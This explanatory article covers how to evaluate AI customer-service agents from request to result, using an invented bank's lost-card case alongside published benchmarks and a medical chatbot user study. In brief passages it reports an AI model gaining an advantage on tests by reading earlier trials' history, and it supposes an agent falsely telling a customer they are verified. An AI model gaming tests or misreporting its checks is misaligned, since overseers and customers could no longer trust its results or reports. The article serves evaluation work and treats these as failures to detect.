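# Evaluating an AI service from request to result: retrieval, actions, refusals and handoffs

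## The parts of an AI service and how a test case is written

Banks, shops and airlines now run services in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, does part of the work of a support clerk. Such a service looks things up in the organisation's documents, answers questions, changes records, declines some requests and passes others to staff. An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it act. Evaluating an agent means giving it requests under controlled conditions and judging what happened against criteria fixed in advance. Reading its replies is not enough, because a mistake in an early step carries into later ones and part of the result is stored in a database that the customer never sees.

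The running example is a fictional bank-support service. The bank, its customers, its policies and every figure given for the service are also invented.

### A lost card, from request to result

A customer types into a bank's app, "I left my wallet on the bus this morning. Please freeze my debit card." The service begins with *retrieval*, a search of the bank's own documents, and finds the lost-card policy and a page on replacement cards. Under the policy, a freeze is for a card the customer expects to find again, such as one mislaid at home. If the card was lost in a public place, the service must cancel it and order a new one. A service that didn't read the policy would wrongly freeze the card. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar case in a simulated bank with a library of 698 documents. The customer has lost a wallet and asks for a freeze, but the card rules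 and the transaction history require the agent to cancel the card.

The service then checks the customer's identity by asking for a name, a date of birth and a postcode and comparing them with the bank's records. It reads the account and finds a debit card ending 4417 and a credit card ending 9052. It explains that cancelling is permanent, and issues the *tool call* to cancel the card only after the customer agrees. A tool call is a structured instruction that the model uses to read or change data in another system. This one specifies an operation (cancel a card), a card (4417) and a reason (lost). Ordinary software carries out the instruction and returns a result, which may be an error. The service then orders the replacement with another tool call and sends a closing message to tell the customer what has happened and when the new card will arrive.

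If the customer had noticed a payment they did not make, under the policy the case would have gone to the bank's fraud team. This would have been a *handoff*, the transfer of an unfinished case, with its information and responsibility, to a person or another agent. A service's *workflow* is the sequence of steps by which it turns a request into an answer, an action, a refusal or a handoff.

Each run leaves a *trace*, the full record of messages, documents retrieved, tool calls, results and any handoff note. An evaluator uses it to find the step where a run went wrong. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* also includes the model's reasoning steps in the trace, and describes grading as attaching structured scores or labels to it.

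The *final state* is what the databases and other systems contain when the run ends, even if the agent's reply describes something different. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI developer Anthropic, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The final state can also be wrong when every step looks right. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which presents 555 simulated business tasks, describes a run in which the agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The reply, the required actions and their order were all fine. Only the check on the final state caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

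### Trials and graders

Anthropic calls a test case (a single test with defined inputs and success criteria) a *task*, and each attempt at it a *trial*. It calls the trace the "transcript" and the final state the "outcome". Each task needs several trials because a model's output varies from run to run. If a service succeeds in 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, it succeeds in three trials in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The probability that a task succeeds in all of k independent trials is called pass^k. A bank should care about pass^k because its service needs to work each time a customer reports a lost card.

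Trials are independent only if each starts from the same state. Li, Ko and colleagues, in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), reset the database and open a separate tool session for every attempt at their 507 business tasks. Without a reset, the invented bank's second trial would begin with card 4417 already cancelled, and a service that did nothing could pass. Data left from earlier trials can also help an agent in less obvious ways. Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of earlier trials.

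A *grader* is whatever scores some aspect of a run, and one test case usually has several. Code is the cheapest kind, and it is fast and easy to debug. A *contract check*, which is a rule about a step's inputs, outputs or effects that code can test, always gives the same result on the same trace. But code can be too rigid. Anthropic describes a benchmark whose grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. The problem is worse with free text. In τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated shop and airline support tasks, code compares the final database with a reference and then searches the agent's replies for prescribed strings, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains. Searching for strings works for an order number, but it would be a poor way to check whether a customer had learned that cancelling a card is permanent, because an agent could explain that in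 many different ways.

A *model grader*, a language model that scores a trace or an answer against written criteria, is better suited to that. It can handle varied wording and judge *groundedness*, which is how well the documents and data the service had support the claims in an answer. It also costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same text, so people have to check its judgements before anyone relies on them.

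The bank checks the model grader against human judgement, but people are slow and expensive, and nobody can read every trace. In *expert review*, people qualified in the service's field therefore judge only selected traces. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, divides the work sensibly. Code checks the order of events, the agent's authority to use each tool, and whether the details submitted match those the customer confirmed. A model judges the wording against a checklist. Reviewers then reassess a selection of traces to test the automated grading, but they don't decide the reported verdicts. However, the reviewers who developed the judge were experts in software engineering, and for a lost-card case the bank would want someone who has handled lost cards.

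### One test case in full

Recent benchmarks describe a test case in much the same terms: a starting database, a customer with a goal, a set of tools, and conditions the run must satisfy. The lost-card case looks like this.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | "I left my wallet on the bus this morning. Please freeze my debit card." |
| Facts the customer gives only if asked | The credit card is safe at home. All recent payments are genuine. The address on file is current. The customer will agree to cancel once the service explains why. |
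| Starting database | Debit card 4417 active; credit card 9052 active; no replacement on order; one postal address |
| Documents needed | Lost-card policy; replacement-card page |
| Permitted actions | Search the documents; check identity; read card and payment records; after the identity check and the customer's agreement, cancel 4417 and order one replacement |
| Forbidden actions | Any card change before the identity check; cancelling without agreement; any change to 9052 or to the address |
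| Required final state | 4417 cancelled with the reason "lost"; one replacement on order to the address on file; 9052 still active; all other customer records unchanged |
| What the customer must be told | The card is cancelled, not frozen; cancelling is permanent; the new card takes up to five working days; how to report an unfamiliar payment |

The service under test receives the request, its general instructions and its tools. It does not receive the required final state or the list of documents needed, which evaluators use to tell whether the service failed to find a document or misread it. Another language model usually plays the customer, working from facts the service isn't given. In a dispute case from Yu and colleagues, the customer opens by complaining that a cash machine paid out $60 and debited $100. The transaction number and other facts are held back so that the service has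 to obtain what it needs, either by asking or by looking in the records it is authorized to read.

Test writers can also script turns in the conversation. In one rule from Shi and colleagues, after the agent freezes a customer's three debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. Simulated customers are convenient and repeatable, but *Lost in Simulation* argues that they are unreliable proxies for human ones. A real person who has just lost a wallet is likely to be less orderly than the table suggests.

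Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls in a test case, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Yu and colleagues worry that an agent in a regulated business can reach the right result by an improper process. Both are right, but about different steps. The case lets the service read the policy and the account in either order, because the order makes no difference to the customer. It fixes the order only where a mistake could do harm, so the service must confirm the customer's identity and agreement before cancelling.

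The remaining part of the case is a severity for each foreseeable failure.

| Failure | Severity | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a card before the identity check succeeds | High | Code |
| Cancels credit card 9052 | High | Code |
| Announces a cancellation while 4417 is still active | High | Code for the card, model for the message |
| Cancels 4417 without the customer's agreement | High | Code for the order, model for the wording |
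| Freezes 4417 and goes no further | Medium | Code |
| Orders no replacement, or two | Medium | Code |
| Passes the case to the fraud team without cause | Low | Code |
| Omits the delivery time | Low | Model |

The three severity levels follow *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The paper leaves the resulting safety score out of its overall reliability average because an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Severity is also separate from passing. A run that omits the delivery time and a run that cancels the wrong card both fail the case, and the severity label records how serious each failure is. The half-finished job rates only medium here because a frozen card at least stops a thief from paying with it. A fraud specialist might disagree, so the bank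 should settle the levels before anyone sees a score.

Test cases contain mistakes more often than one might expect. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of that benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has made a broad set of corrections to its airline, retail and telecom tasks. Anthropic suggests that before a case is used, two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passes. It also recommends writing a reference solution, a worked run that satisfies every grader, to prove that the case is solvable. Shi and colleagues went further and had two reviewers who hadn't helped write the tasks audit each one. The reviewers checked the expected database and the list of documents, and worked through at least one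 valid solution by hand. In the bank's case, such a reviewer might well ask whether a taxi is a public place. If the policy doesn't cover this, the fault is in the policy and can't be fixed by changing the grader.

### The thousand cases

A single case shows how the service handles one situation. The bank's test set has 1,000, in four groups.

| What the service should do | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
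| Answer a question | 600 | What does a replacement card cost? |
| Change an account | 250 | Cancel a card lost on a bus |
| Refuse | 60 | Release card details to a caller who fails the identity check |
| Hand the case to a person | 90 | A lost card, followed by a payment the customer does not recognise |

The set needs cases where acting is right and cases where it is wrong, because either kind alone would reward a service that always acts or one that never does. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately without doing anything scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones, because in some tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the grader checks nothing else. The invented bank's 600 questions and 60 refusals should also leave customers' records unchanged, so a grader that checked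 only those records would give an idle service at least 66%. Each case includes required messages to prevent this.

An agent that attempts a task can also obey its prohibitions without completing it. Banerjee and colleagues ran sixteen systems on 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions. The systems obeyed all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs, but met every requirement of the task in only 66.8%. Testing only the prohibitions would have produced only the higher figure. Conversely, Anthropic notes that if a team tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should, it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

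The bank's service can make two kinds of refusal error. A *missed refusal* occurs when it complies with a request it should have declined, and a *wrongful refusal* occurs when it declines a request it should have met. The best way to catch both is to write pairs of nearly identical cases. If the customer left the wallet at a friend's house and will collect it tonight, the service should freeze the card, not cancel it. If the person typing cannot pass the identity check, the service should change nothing, however plausible the story about the bus.

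## Why a good model score does not show that the service works

Testing the parts of the service separately would be faster for the bank than running 1,000 cases from request to result, but a service can do well on every part and still fail a large share of its customers. The separate tests could measure how often the search finds the right policy, how often the model reads a policy correctly, and how often it fills in a tool call without a mistake. Shi and colleagues note that most earlier benchmarks test either retrieval or tool use on its own.

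### Four steps at 95%

Suppose a lost-card request takes four steps: finding the policy, checking the customer's identity, cancelling the card and ordering a replacement. Each step succeeds in 95% of runs, and the request succeeds only if all four steps do. If failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of a failure at another, the request succeeds in about 81.5% of runs (0.95⁴), so almost one request in five fails.

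Independence is an assumption, and without it the success rate can be anything from 80% to 95%. Suppose there are 100 runs, with five failures at each of the four steps. At most 95 runs can succeed, because five fail at the search whatever happens later. Exactly 95 succeed if the failures at every step fall in those same five runs. At least 80 succeed, because 20 failures can affect at most 20 runs, and exactly 80 succeed if no two failures fall in the same run. For steps with failure probabilities f₁ to fₙ, the success rate is at most 1 minus the largest f, and at least 1 minus their sum (or zero, if the sum is above 1). The range widens quickly as steps are added. Ten steps at 95% each give a success rate between 50% and 95%, compared with 59.9% under independence.

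Real steps are rarely independent, because an early error often causes a later one. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of retrieval systems, describes how this happens when a system searches once and then writes. The model cannot request a missing document, so it may make something up. In the voice tests in Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, when an agent mishears a name or an email address, the identity check fails and so does everything after it. Several steps can also fail for the same reason, such as a muddled message that makes the whole case harder. Both effects concentrate failures in the same runs and move the success rate towards 95%. The rate moves towards 80% if different steps tend to fail for different customers. With an unusual account, the search might fail even though the cancellation would be easy, while an ordinary account with six cards might be easy to look up but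 hard to act on.

How the bank measured the 95% also matters. If it tested each step by supplying correct results from the earlier ones, each figure is the step's success rate when all earlier steps succeed. The overall success rate would then be 81.5% however the steps depend on one another, as long as the supplied inputs resemble those that reach each step in real runs. Real services may do somewhat better, because an agent that finds the wrong policy can search again. The calculation shows that 95% per step can mean a lower rate overall, but the bank has to test complete runs to measure the actual rate.

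### A simulated bank with hidden tools

The March 2026 paper by Shi and colleagues reports complete runs on 97 tasks, in which only the final state counts towards success. The 698 documents cover 21 product categories and total about 195,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The average task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent must find a tool's exact name and unlock it before calling it. For example, an agent that never finds the page about closing a debit card cannot close one.

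One task shows why steps that look easy can be hard in combination. A customer asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business current account, close a personal current account and open a new savings account, in that order. Opening or closing an account takes little more than a tool call. But the bank refuses a business account to anyone who has a closed account on record, so closing the savings account first would block the business account. A new savings account requires an existing account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the personal account would leave the customer with only a 12-day-old one. The agent has to find these rules in separate documents, open both new accounts before closing the old ones, explain the new order to a customer who objects to it, and make 12 tool calls in the correct sequence.

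The best configuration succeeded in 25.5% of runs. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before replying, and searched the documents with command-line tools. No configuration exceeded 13.4% when success required getting a task right four times in a row.

A score that low might mean that the test was faulty. To check, Shi and colleagues had two people with customer-service expertise read 194 of the conversations. They found only four in which the simulated customer made an error that could have prevented a correct agent from succeeding, so these errors explain few of the failures. The researchers also ran the agents without access to the documents. The average score fell to about 2%, which shows that the tasks depend on the documents. It stayed above zero only because two tasks check that an agent does not invent information.

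### Replacing one part with a perfect one

An agent that fails such a task may not have found the right documents, or may have found them and misused them. Shi and colleagues separated these possibilities by removing the search. They gave the model exactly the documents each task required and changed nothing else. If search were the only problem, the scores should have risen to nearly 100%.

| Model | Searching by command line | Given the exact documents | Gain in points |
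|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% | 4 |

The best score with perfect documents was 39.7%. Sierra compares this figure, rounded to 40%, with the 25% for the best ordinary configuration, but the two scores come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't show how much better documents help any one model. GPT-5.2 gained only seven points from perfect documents, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 15. The ranking also changed: GPT-5.2 with high reasoning came fifth of six when it was given the right documents and first when it had to find them. A bank that chose its model by testing how well each one applied a policy would have ranked the best performer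 on the whole path near the bottom. The bank shouldn't give much weight to the gap between first and second, though, because the leaders are close together and each of the 97 tasks is worth about a point.

Claude Opus 4.5's 15-point gain from the substitution is the net share of runs in which better documents were enough to turn failure into success. It excludes runs in which the agent searched badly and would also have misapplied the policy, because those runs still fail after the substitution. Bad searches may therefore occur in much more than 15% of runs.

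Giving a model only the right documents fills gaps in its information and also spares it from sorting relevant pages from irrelevant ones. When Shi and colleagues gave the whole library to the models that could accept it, the best result was about 12%, even though no information was missing. Part of the apparent gain from finding the right documents must therefore come from leaving out some 680 wrong ones.

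About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs still failed when it had every necessary document and no distracting material. Shi and colleagues also used language models to sort failures from all the configurations into types, so the shares are rough. In about 14.5% of these failures, the agent mishandled how products affect one another, for instance by recommending a savings account with a bonus rate when another account paid more without one. In about 4%, it relied on something it should have checked. For example, an agent opens a dispute over a payment, and the bank's system shows that the dispute is under review. The customer then says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money, and many agents pay it, an error that better search would not prevent.

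The invented bank can use the same method on its lost-card case. It gives the service the lost-card policy directly and runs the case again. If the service still freezes card 4417, it has misread or ignored the policy. If it now cancels the card, the bank can check the search first. The bank can also supply the correct decision along with the policy, "cancel 4417 and order one replacement", to see whether the service makes the right tool calls. Each substitution requires a known right answer for the part it replaces, and the test case already lists the documents needed and the final state. Each version needs several trials, as any test case does.

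The models in the table are about a year old, and scores have roughly doubled since then. The top three models on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* leaderboard, kept by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, were Qwen3.8 Max (51.3%), Grok 4.6 (50.7%) and Muse Spark 1.3 (50.5%) in December 2026.

The set-up differs slightly from the one that produced 25.5%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the same number of tasks, with five attempts at each, but a different model plays the customer, and the agent searches by keyword and text pattern instead of using a full command line. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August that it had also adopted Sierra's revised tasks and grader, which correct errors in grading runs where the agent recovered from a setback. It reported that scores rose slightly across the tests it updated that day. If better grading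 raised scores only slightly, most of the improvement would have come from the models, though the differences in set-up make it impossible to say exactly how much. The leading model still fails nearly half of the tasks. These tasks are harder than an ordinary day's requests at a bank, so the figure does not predict how often a real service would fail.

### When the customer is part of the path

All of these scores come from tests with simulated customers, who remember their facts and reliably state them. A real customer has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it, and any of these steps can go wrong even when the model performs well. The largest gap between a model's score and its users' results comes from medicine.

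Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that led them to choose it. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a website they trusted. Each group supplied 600 responses.

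The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

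Giving a model the full scenario also replaces a real part of the service with a perfect one, in this case a user who passes on every detail and adopts whatever answer comes back. Bean and colleagues could see roughly where real users departed from this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with more than 90% when they had the full text, so some information did not reach them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

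Information was also lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and people had to choose among them. Many people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their final answer. The models also made their own mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

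Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. When Bean and colleagues matched medical exam questions to the scenarios, models sometimes scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while their users scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient also produced better results than real people achieved. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and their scores on each scenario showed no relationship to real people's scores. This adds to the doubts about simulated customers in banking tests, although a lost card is easier to describe than a strange headache.

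The study has limitations. The researchers collected the responses between August and October 2024, and newer models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect such models to do better on medical benchmarks but leave open whether their users would benefit. As Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, the participants were also imagining an illness, not describing their own symptoms. They still conclude that answering a fully described case does not show that a system can obtain the same details in conversation.

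Sorin and Klang also describe a more encouraging trial in China with 2,138 participants. A chatbot called PreA took patients' histories and wrote a report for the specialist before the appointment. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with PreA and 4.41 without it, and patients rated communication more highly. The trial measured time and satisfaction, not whether patients understood their condition, so it doesn't contradict Bean and colleagues. It suggests that results depend heavily on how the service divides the work. PreA collected a history for a doctor, whereas participants in the British study had to decide for themselves what to mention and which suggestion to believe.

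The invented bank's lost-card request mentions the bus, which makes the loss a public one. Many customers would type only "I can't find my card." A model that reads the complete case and chooses to cancel the card has shown that it can apply the policy, but the bank still has to find out whether the service asks where the card went missing.

### Tracing a failure to its step

A serious drawback of testing the whole path is that the score alone doesn't show which step to repair. If the bank's service succeeds in 81.5% of runs, each of its four steps could be failing 5% of the time, or one could be failing 18.5% of the time while the other three work perfectly. Substitution helps, but it requires rerunning cases with each part replaced in turn, so a team with hundreds of failed traces needs some way to decide where to look.

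*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) turns each trace into a graph. Every step is a point, and an arrow runs from each step to any later step that uses its output. The graph is *acyclic*, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. There are five kinds of step: planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, running it, and writing up the result. A model grader scores each step from 1 to 5 against criteria for its kind. It judges the plan against the customer's request and each later step by how it used the information it received, so a step that handles bad input sensibly passes.

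The method then goes through the graph in order. A step fails if it scores below a set threshold, usually 3. For each failed step, the method checks the steps that feed into it. If none of them failed, the step is a *root cause*. Otherwise, the method treats the failure as a consequence and links it to the lowest-scoring step that feeds into it.

Guo and colleagues tried this on three business workflows, in customer service, data analysis and document processing. Experts rated 987 steps in 150 traces and judged that 195 steps had failed. The researchers then compared four ways of finding the failed steps.

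| Method | Failed steps found | False alarms | Root cause correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the final output only | 41% | 8% | Not applicable |
| 47 hand-written rules | 58% | 5% | 45% |
| Grade each step, no graph | 67% | 15% | 38% |
| Grade each step, with graph | 89% | 7% | 72% |

The graph method found 2.17 times as many failed steps as grading the final output. The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that receives only the final output can detect an earlier failure only if it visibly damages the result, so it was bound to miss many of the 195 failed steps. The ratio also counts steps, not requests, so it doesn't mean that whole-path testing overlooks half of all failed requests. Grading each step without the graph is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model grader and criteria. Compared with that, the graph raised detection from 67% to 89% and nearly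 doubled root-cause accuracy, to 72%. Human experts working separately agreed on the root cause 81% of the time, so 72% is close to what people achieve. When the method identified the wrong root cause, it usually pointed to a step next to the right one.

The results also give a rough measure of how much steps depend on one another. Of 847 step failures across 450 cases, 63% were counted as consequences of an earlier failure. The true share may be lower, since the method counts a step's failure as a consequence whenever a step that feeds into it has failed, even if it would have failed anyway.

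To check the root causes, Guo and colleagues took 30 failed traces, replaced the output of the blamed step in each with a correct one, and scored the later steps again. In one customer-service trace, the fault was a wrong tool choice at the second step. After the correction, the scores of the next three steps rose from 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3 to 4.6, 4.3 and 4.1. The later steps improved in 26 of the 30 traces. Some of that improvement may come from the grader scoring more generously when the context looks right, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from a real repair.

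Perhaps the most persuasive evidence comes from a four-month trial, in which the method helped engineers find a bug in the customer-service workflow. The bug was cutting short the text of retrieved policies, and 23% of the workflow's failures began at that retrieval step. Fixing it reduced the failure rate by eight percentage points. A team that knew only the overall failure rate could easily have spent the trial rewriting the model's instructions instead.

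The method works best when steps follow a fairly fixed order. About 12% of the traces did not fit an acyclic graph, mostly because the agent had retried something. Guo and colleagues handle retries by laying out the attempts in sequence, but root-cause accuracy on these traces still fell to 58%. In a simulation, the graph lost most of its advantage once about 60% of traces had loops or branches that did not fit. Agents that work in parallel and pass tasks around without recording their dependencies are especially hard to trace. The main results come from a single organisation. On outside benchmarks, the method still found 78% to 83% of failed steps, but it identified the right root cause in only 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, 55% of its airline tasks and 52% of a set of programming tasks.

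Document-heavy services may be among the harder ones to trace. In the simulated bank of Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 made an average of 18.5 searches per task and Claude Opus 4.5 made 8.7. Guo and colleagues unroll a loop for at most five rounds, and an agent that repeatedly searches and reads could exceed that limit. Substitution avoids this problem because the simulated bank can give the agent the right documents regardless of how it would have searched for them.

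## Checking actions with rules that code can verify

Engineers can trace a failure only after detecting it, and ordinary code can detect most failures in actions. When the bank's service cancels a card, the tool call appears in the trace, the card's status changes in the database, and the *write log*, an ordered list of every change to the bank's records, gains an entry. A contract check compares this evidence with a rule, and it takes little enough computation that the bank can run it on every trace.

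### The contract for cancelling a card

A full contract covers what must be true before an action, what the action must change, and what must stay the same. Here is the contract for the lost-card case.

| Kind of rule | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The call names an existing tool, one card and a reason from the permitted list | Tool call |
| Permission | An identity check for this customer succeeded earlier in the conversation | Result from the identity system |
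| Precondition | The card belongs to that customer and is active | Starting database |
| Order | The service explains that cancelling is permanent, the customer agrees, and only then does the service issue the call | Sequence of the trace |
| Effect | The write log shows exactly one cancellation, of card 4417, with the reason "lost" | Write log, final state |
| No other change | No other record differs from the starting database, apart from one replacement order, which has its own contract | Both databases |
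| Truthful report | The closing message claims only actions that appear in the write log, and mentions all of them | Closing message, write log |

Wherever possible, a rule should rely on evidence that the model did not write. An agent can type "Thank you, you're verified" without having checked anything, so the permission rule uses the identity system's own result. For the same reason, the effect rule counts log entries rather than tool calls. If the card system cancels 4417 but its reply gets lost, an agent may reasonably try again. The second call changes nothing, and the log still contains one cancellation. But if the agent repeated an order for a replacement, the customer would receive two cards.

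The rule against other changes needs a list of exceptions for fields that change in every run, such as the time of the customer's last login. Otherwise, every trace would fail. But a list that is too broad can let errors through. If the test's author exempts the whole customer profile because of the login time, the check will also miss a changed address.

Code can only partly apply two of these rules. It can confirm that a customer's message came between the explanation and the cancellation, but it can't reliably tell whether "I suppose so, if I have to" counts as agreement, or extract a list of claims from "That's all sorted for you." The bank can have a model grader interpret both messages, or it can redesign the service so that no interpretation is needed. A confirmation button in the app would record the customer's agreement in the log, and a template filled in from the write log could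 supply the factual part of the closing message.

A bank can also build some rules into its tools, as Sierra did for part of τ-bench. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the tool for booking flights accepts any number of paid bags, so the agent has to work out the right number from the airline's policy, which sets a different free allowance for each membership level and cabin. If the bank's card tool refused every cancellation without a successful identity check, the model could not break that rule. The contract check would still be worth running, because the tool might have a bug.

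### Tool, arguments, effect and order

When a customer asks to cancel card 4417, the service can fail in several ways, and each needs a separate check. It might freeze the card instead, or call the cancellation tool with card number 9052. Code can detect these errors by checking the tool name and card number in the call. The service might also send a correct call to a card system that is down, so that 4417 stays active. Code must check the database to detect this. Or the service might cancel 4417 before checking the customer's identity. This leaves the database exactly as a correct run would, so code must check the order of steps in the trace.

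Separate verdicts also show engineers what to repair. Sierra's researchers read 36 failed runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the shop tasks. About 55% involved a wrong argument or wrong information given to the customer. In another 25% the agent made the wrong decision, and in 19% it completed only part of the request. In one case of a wrong decision, a customer wanted to exchange two items from an order, but the rules allowed only one exchange per order. The agent exchanged one item immediately, which made it impossible to exchange the other. The tool and its arguments were valid, but the agent should have listed both items before making the exchange.

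Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used code alone to check every tool call in a run. A call is valid if the tool exists, the arguments have the right form, the preconditions hold at that moment, and any value carried over from an earlier step is available and of the right type. The code replays the calls in order and stops at the first invalid one. It then assigns the error to one of five types, which in the bank's case might look like this:

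- schema: the call leaves out the reason for cancelling
- dependency: the card number does not come from any earlier lookup
- precondition: the customer has not yet passed the identity check
- state consistency: the card is already cancelled
- information: the agent enters a delivery address that nobody has given it

The method does not require one particular sequence, so an agent that finds an unexpected but workable route loses nothing.

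In one experiment, an agent built on GPT-5.4 wrote a plan for each of 200 tasks and then followed it unchecked. It reached the correct result in 94% of runs, but every call was valid in only 47% of them. At least half of its successes therefore included a call that the system could not properly execute. When a second model checked the plan before the agent acted, the share of runs with only valid calls rose to 94%.

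An invalid call is often harmless, because the tool rejects it and the agent tries something else. It matters more when a retry costs money, or when the real system is less strict than the test and accepts the call. A valid call can also be wrong. If the service verifies the customer's identity, gets their agreement and then mistakenly cancels card 9052, every call passes these checks. Finding the mistake requires comparing the calls with what the customer needed.

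### Comparing final states

τ-bench made that comparison a standard way of grading customer-service agents. For each task, the author lists the correct changes, and code compares the database they would produce with the one the agent left. The agent can ask its questions in any order and look up whatever it likes, since reading a record does not alter it.

The method requires each task to have only one correct outcome. If the instructions for a simulated customer don't mention a preferred payment method, the customer may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next. An agent that correctly follows the customer's choice would then fail half the time. To fix this, Sierra's researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, read the tasks with low success rates and rewrote ambiguous instructions.

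Real requests often have several acceptable results. Suppose the bank's customer has a home and a work address on file and would accept the new card at either. The simplest solution is to list both final states and pass a run that matches either one. But allowing two delivery speeds would increase the list to four states, and also allowing two card designs would increase it to eight.

Conditions are easier to maintain than a long list. The test could require card 4417 to be cancelled, one replacement to be on order to an address on file, and everything else to be unchanged. This works if the customer doesn't care which address the bank uses. If the customer chose the work address during the conversation, the test would wrongly accept the home address, so the code has to read the chosen address from the trace and check that the bank used it. An unchanged database might also be correct, because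 a customer who learns that cancelling is permanent may decide to ring the bus company first. The test should accept a still-active card only if the customer declined the cancellation.

Sierra's researchers describe a matching final state as necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it. When they ran GPT-4o without the policy document, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. Most of the shop policy is close to common sense, so an agent can usually produce the right final database without reading it. The order and permission rules in the bank's contract cover some of what comparing final states misses, including correct outcomes reached by breaking procedure.

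### Measuring consistency with pass^k

All these verdicts apply to a single run. To estimate pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row, the bank runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for one task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k runs, and the top counts the groups that contain only successes. If c is smaller than k, the estimate is zero. The bank then averages the estimates over all tasks.

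For example, if a task succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, the τ-bench estimate for k = 4 is 15/70, or 21.4%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 31.6%. The τ-bench estimator is unbiased, but the fourth-power method gives results that are too high on average. With few runs, the observed rate can be well above or below the true one, and taking the fourth power magnifies overestimates more than underestimates.

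Two services with the same average success rate, such as 90% of runs over 100 tasks, can have very different values of pass^k.

| How the failures fall | Success in one run | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 65.6% |
| 50 tasks always succeed, 50 succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 70.5% |
| 90 tasks always succeed, 10 always fail | 90% | 90% |

If the average success rate is 90%, pass^4 must be between 65.6% and 90%. It is lowest when every task has the same success rate, because variation between tasks raises the average of the fourth powers of their success rates. It cannot exceed 90% because no task can succeed four times in a row more often than it succeeds once.

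The services in the first and last rows fail the same number of customers if every task is equally common, but they need different repairs. In the last row, engineers can reliably reproduce the ten failing tasks, and the bank can send those requests to staff until they are fixed. In the first row, any kind of request may fail, and a test that passes today may fail tomorrow. Running each task once would give about 90% for both services and would not show this difference.

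GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the shop tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if every task had been equally hard, and 61% if each task had always succeeded or always failed. The model therefore solved some tasks reliably, but on many others it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

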